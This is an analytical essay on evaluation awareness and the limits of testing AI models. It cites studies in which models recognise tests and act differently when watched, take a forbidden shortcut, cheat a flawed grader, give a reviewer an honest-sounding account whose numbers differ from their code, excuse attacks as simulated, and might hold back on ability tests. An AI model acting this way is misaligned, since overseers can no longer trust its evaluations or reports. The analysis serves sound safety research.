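To evade a check on purpose, a model needs some idea of when and how it is being checked. Recent models often consider this. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to an account of the findings in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

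Apollo Research (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, warns that a system capable of both deception and recognizing tests could look harmless in an evaluation and behave differently after release. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of test prompts and behaves perfectly on those, but fails on the rest as often as it would in real use. Then 3,000 test outputs without a failure provide only as much evidence as 300 from real use, and support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. If the model recognizes every test prompt, they support no bound at all. This is true even with a perfect labeler.

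A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. Anthropic's guidelines allow Claude to say that it may be in a test, but ask it to act the same either way. It is harder to find out whether Claude does so than how often it suspects a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Investigators used interpretability tools to look inside the model during automated audits, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. It did so in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In the post, cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

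A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it). A tester who saw only the 7% result would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate without the sentence by a factor of almost five.

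This was a few days' work on a single artificial environment, and the post calls its findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated on another task with a flawed grader. The post also describes how the model's explanation misled a hurried reviewer, which is very relevant to weak labels. The author skimmed runs that an automatic grader had correctly marked as cheating and at first took them for false alarms, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. The numbers in that account differed from the ones in the model's code.

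OpenAI has found the opposite pattern. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behavior on a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behavior in similar situations from real use of its coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and that their written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

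The gap seems to come partly from how the models interpreted the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in their inputs, perhaps because they treated the warning as a trick. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and the sample was only six models. Still, models that scored better in the test tended to do better in real use, so the test was somewhat useful for comparing them.

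This is a counterexample to the idea that models always behave better when they suspect a test, and it makes a general habit of hiding bad behavior less likely for these models on this task. It is less reassuring for a certifier, because the bound from a clean test holds only if the model behaves in the test as it does in use, and these models' behavior depended on what they took the test to measure. Here the test erred in the safe direction by making the models look worse than they were. To find this out, OpenAI had to compare the test results with records of real use, which are available only after release and only for failures that its monitors can recognize.

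A model can also use its suspicion of being tested to excuse bad behavior. In simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated. Good behavior by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because a model that behaves well only when observed would act the same way.

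### What a low-risk finding can rest on

Developers have to decide whether to release a model without solving the identification problem. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covers three threats, one of which is misalignment in high-stakes settings, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low.

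METR reviewed Anthropic's report in October and, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

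If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, we can rule out that risk without knowing which policy the model follows. An argument from limited ability therefore avoids the identification problem, but it doesn't help much with smaller violations, which may be well within the model's ability. For example, it would do little to support a certificate that fewer than 0.1% of a coding model's outputs contain a security flaw, because the model can easily produce such flaws.

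The argument also weakens as models become more capable, and its evidence comes from ability tests, which give only a lower limit on what a model can do. A result comes close to the model's true ability only if the model tries. A developer can reduce this doubt by training the model on the test task or giving it as much help as possible. But if the model may be deceptive, a poor result can mean either that it couldn't do the task or that it held back, and a labeler too weak to do the task can't tell which.
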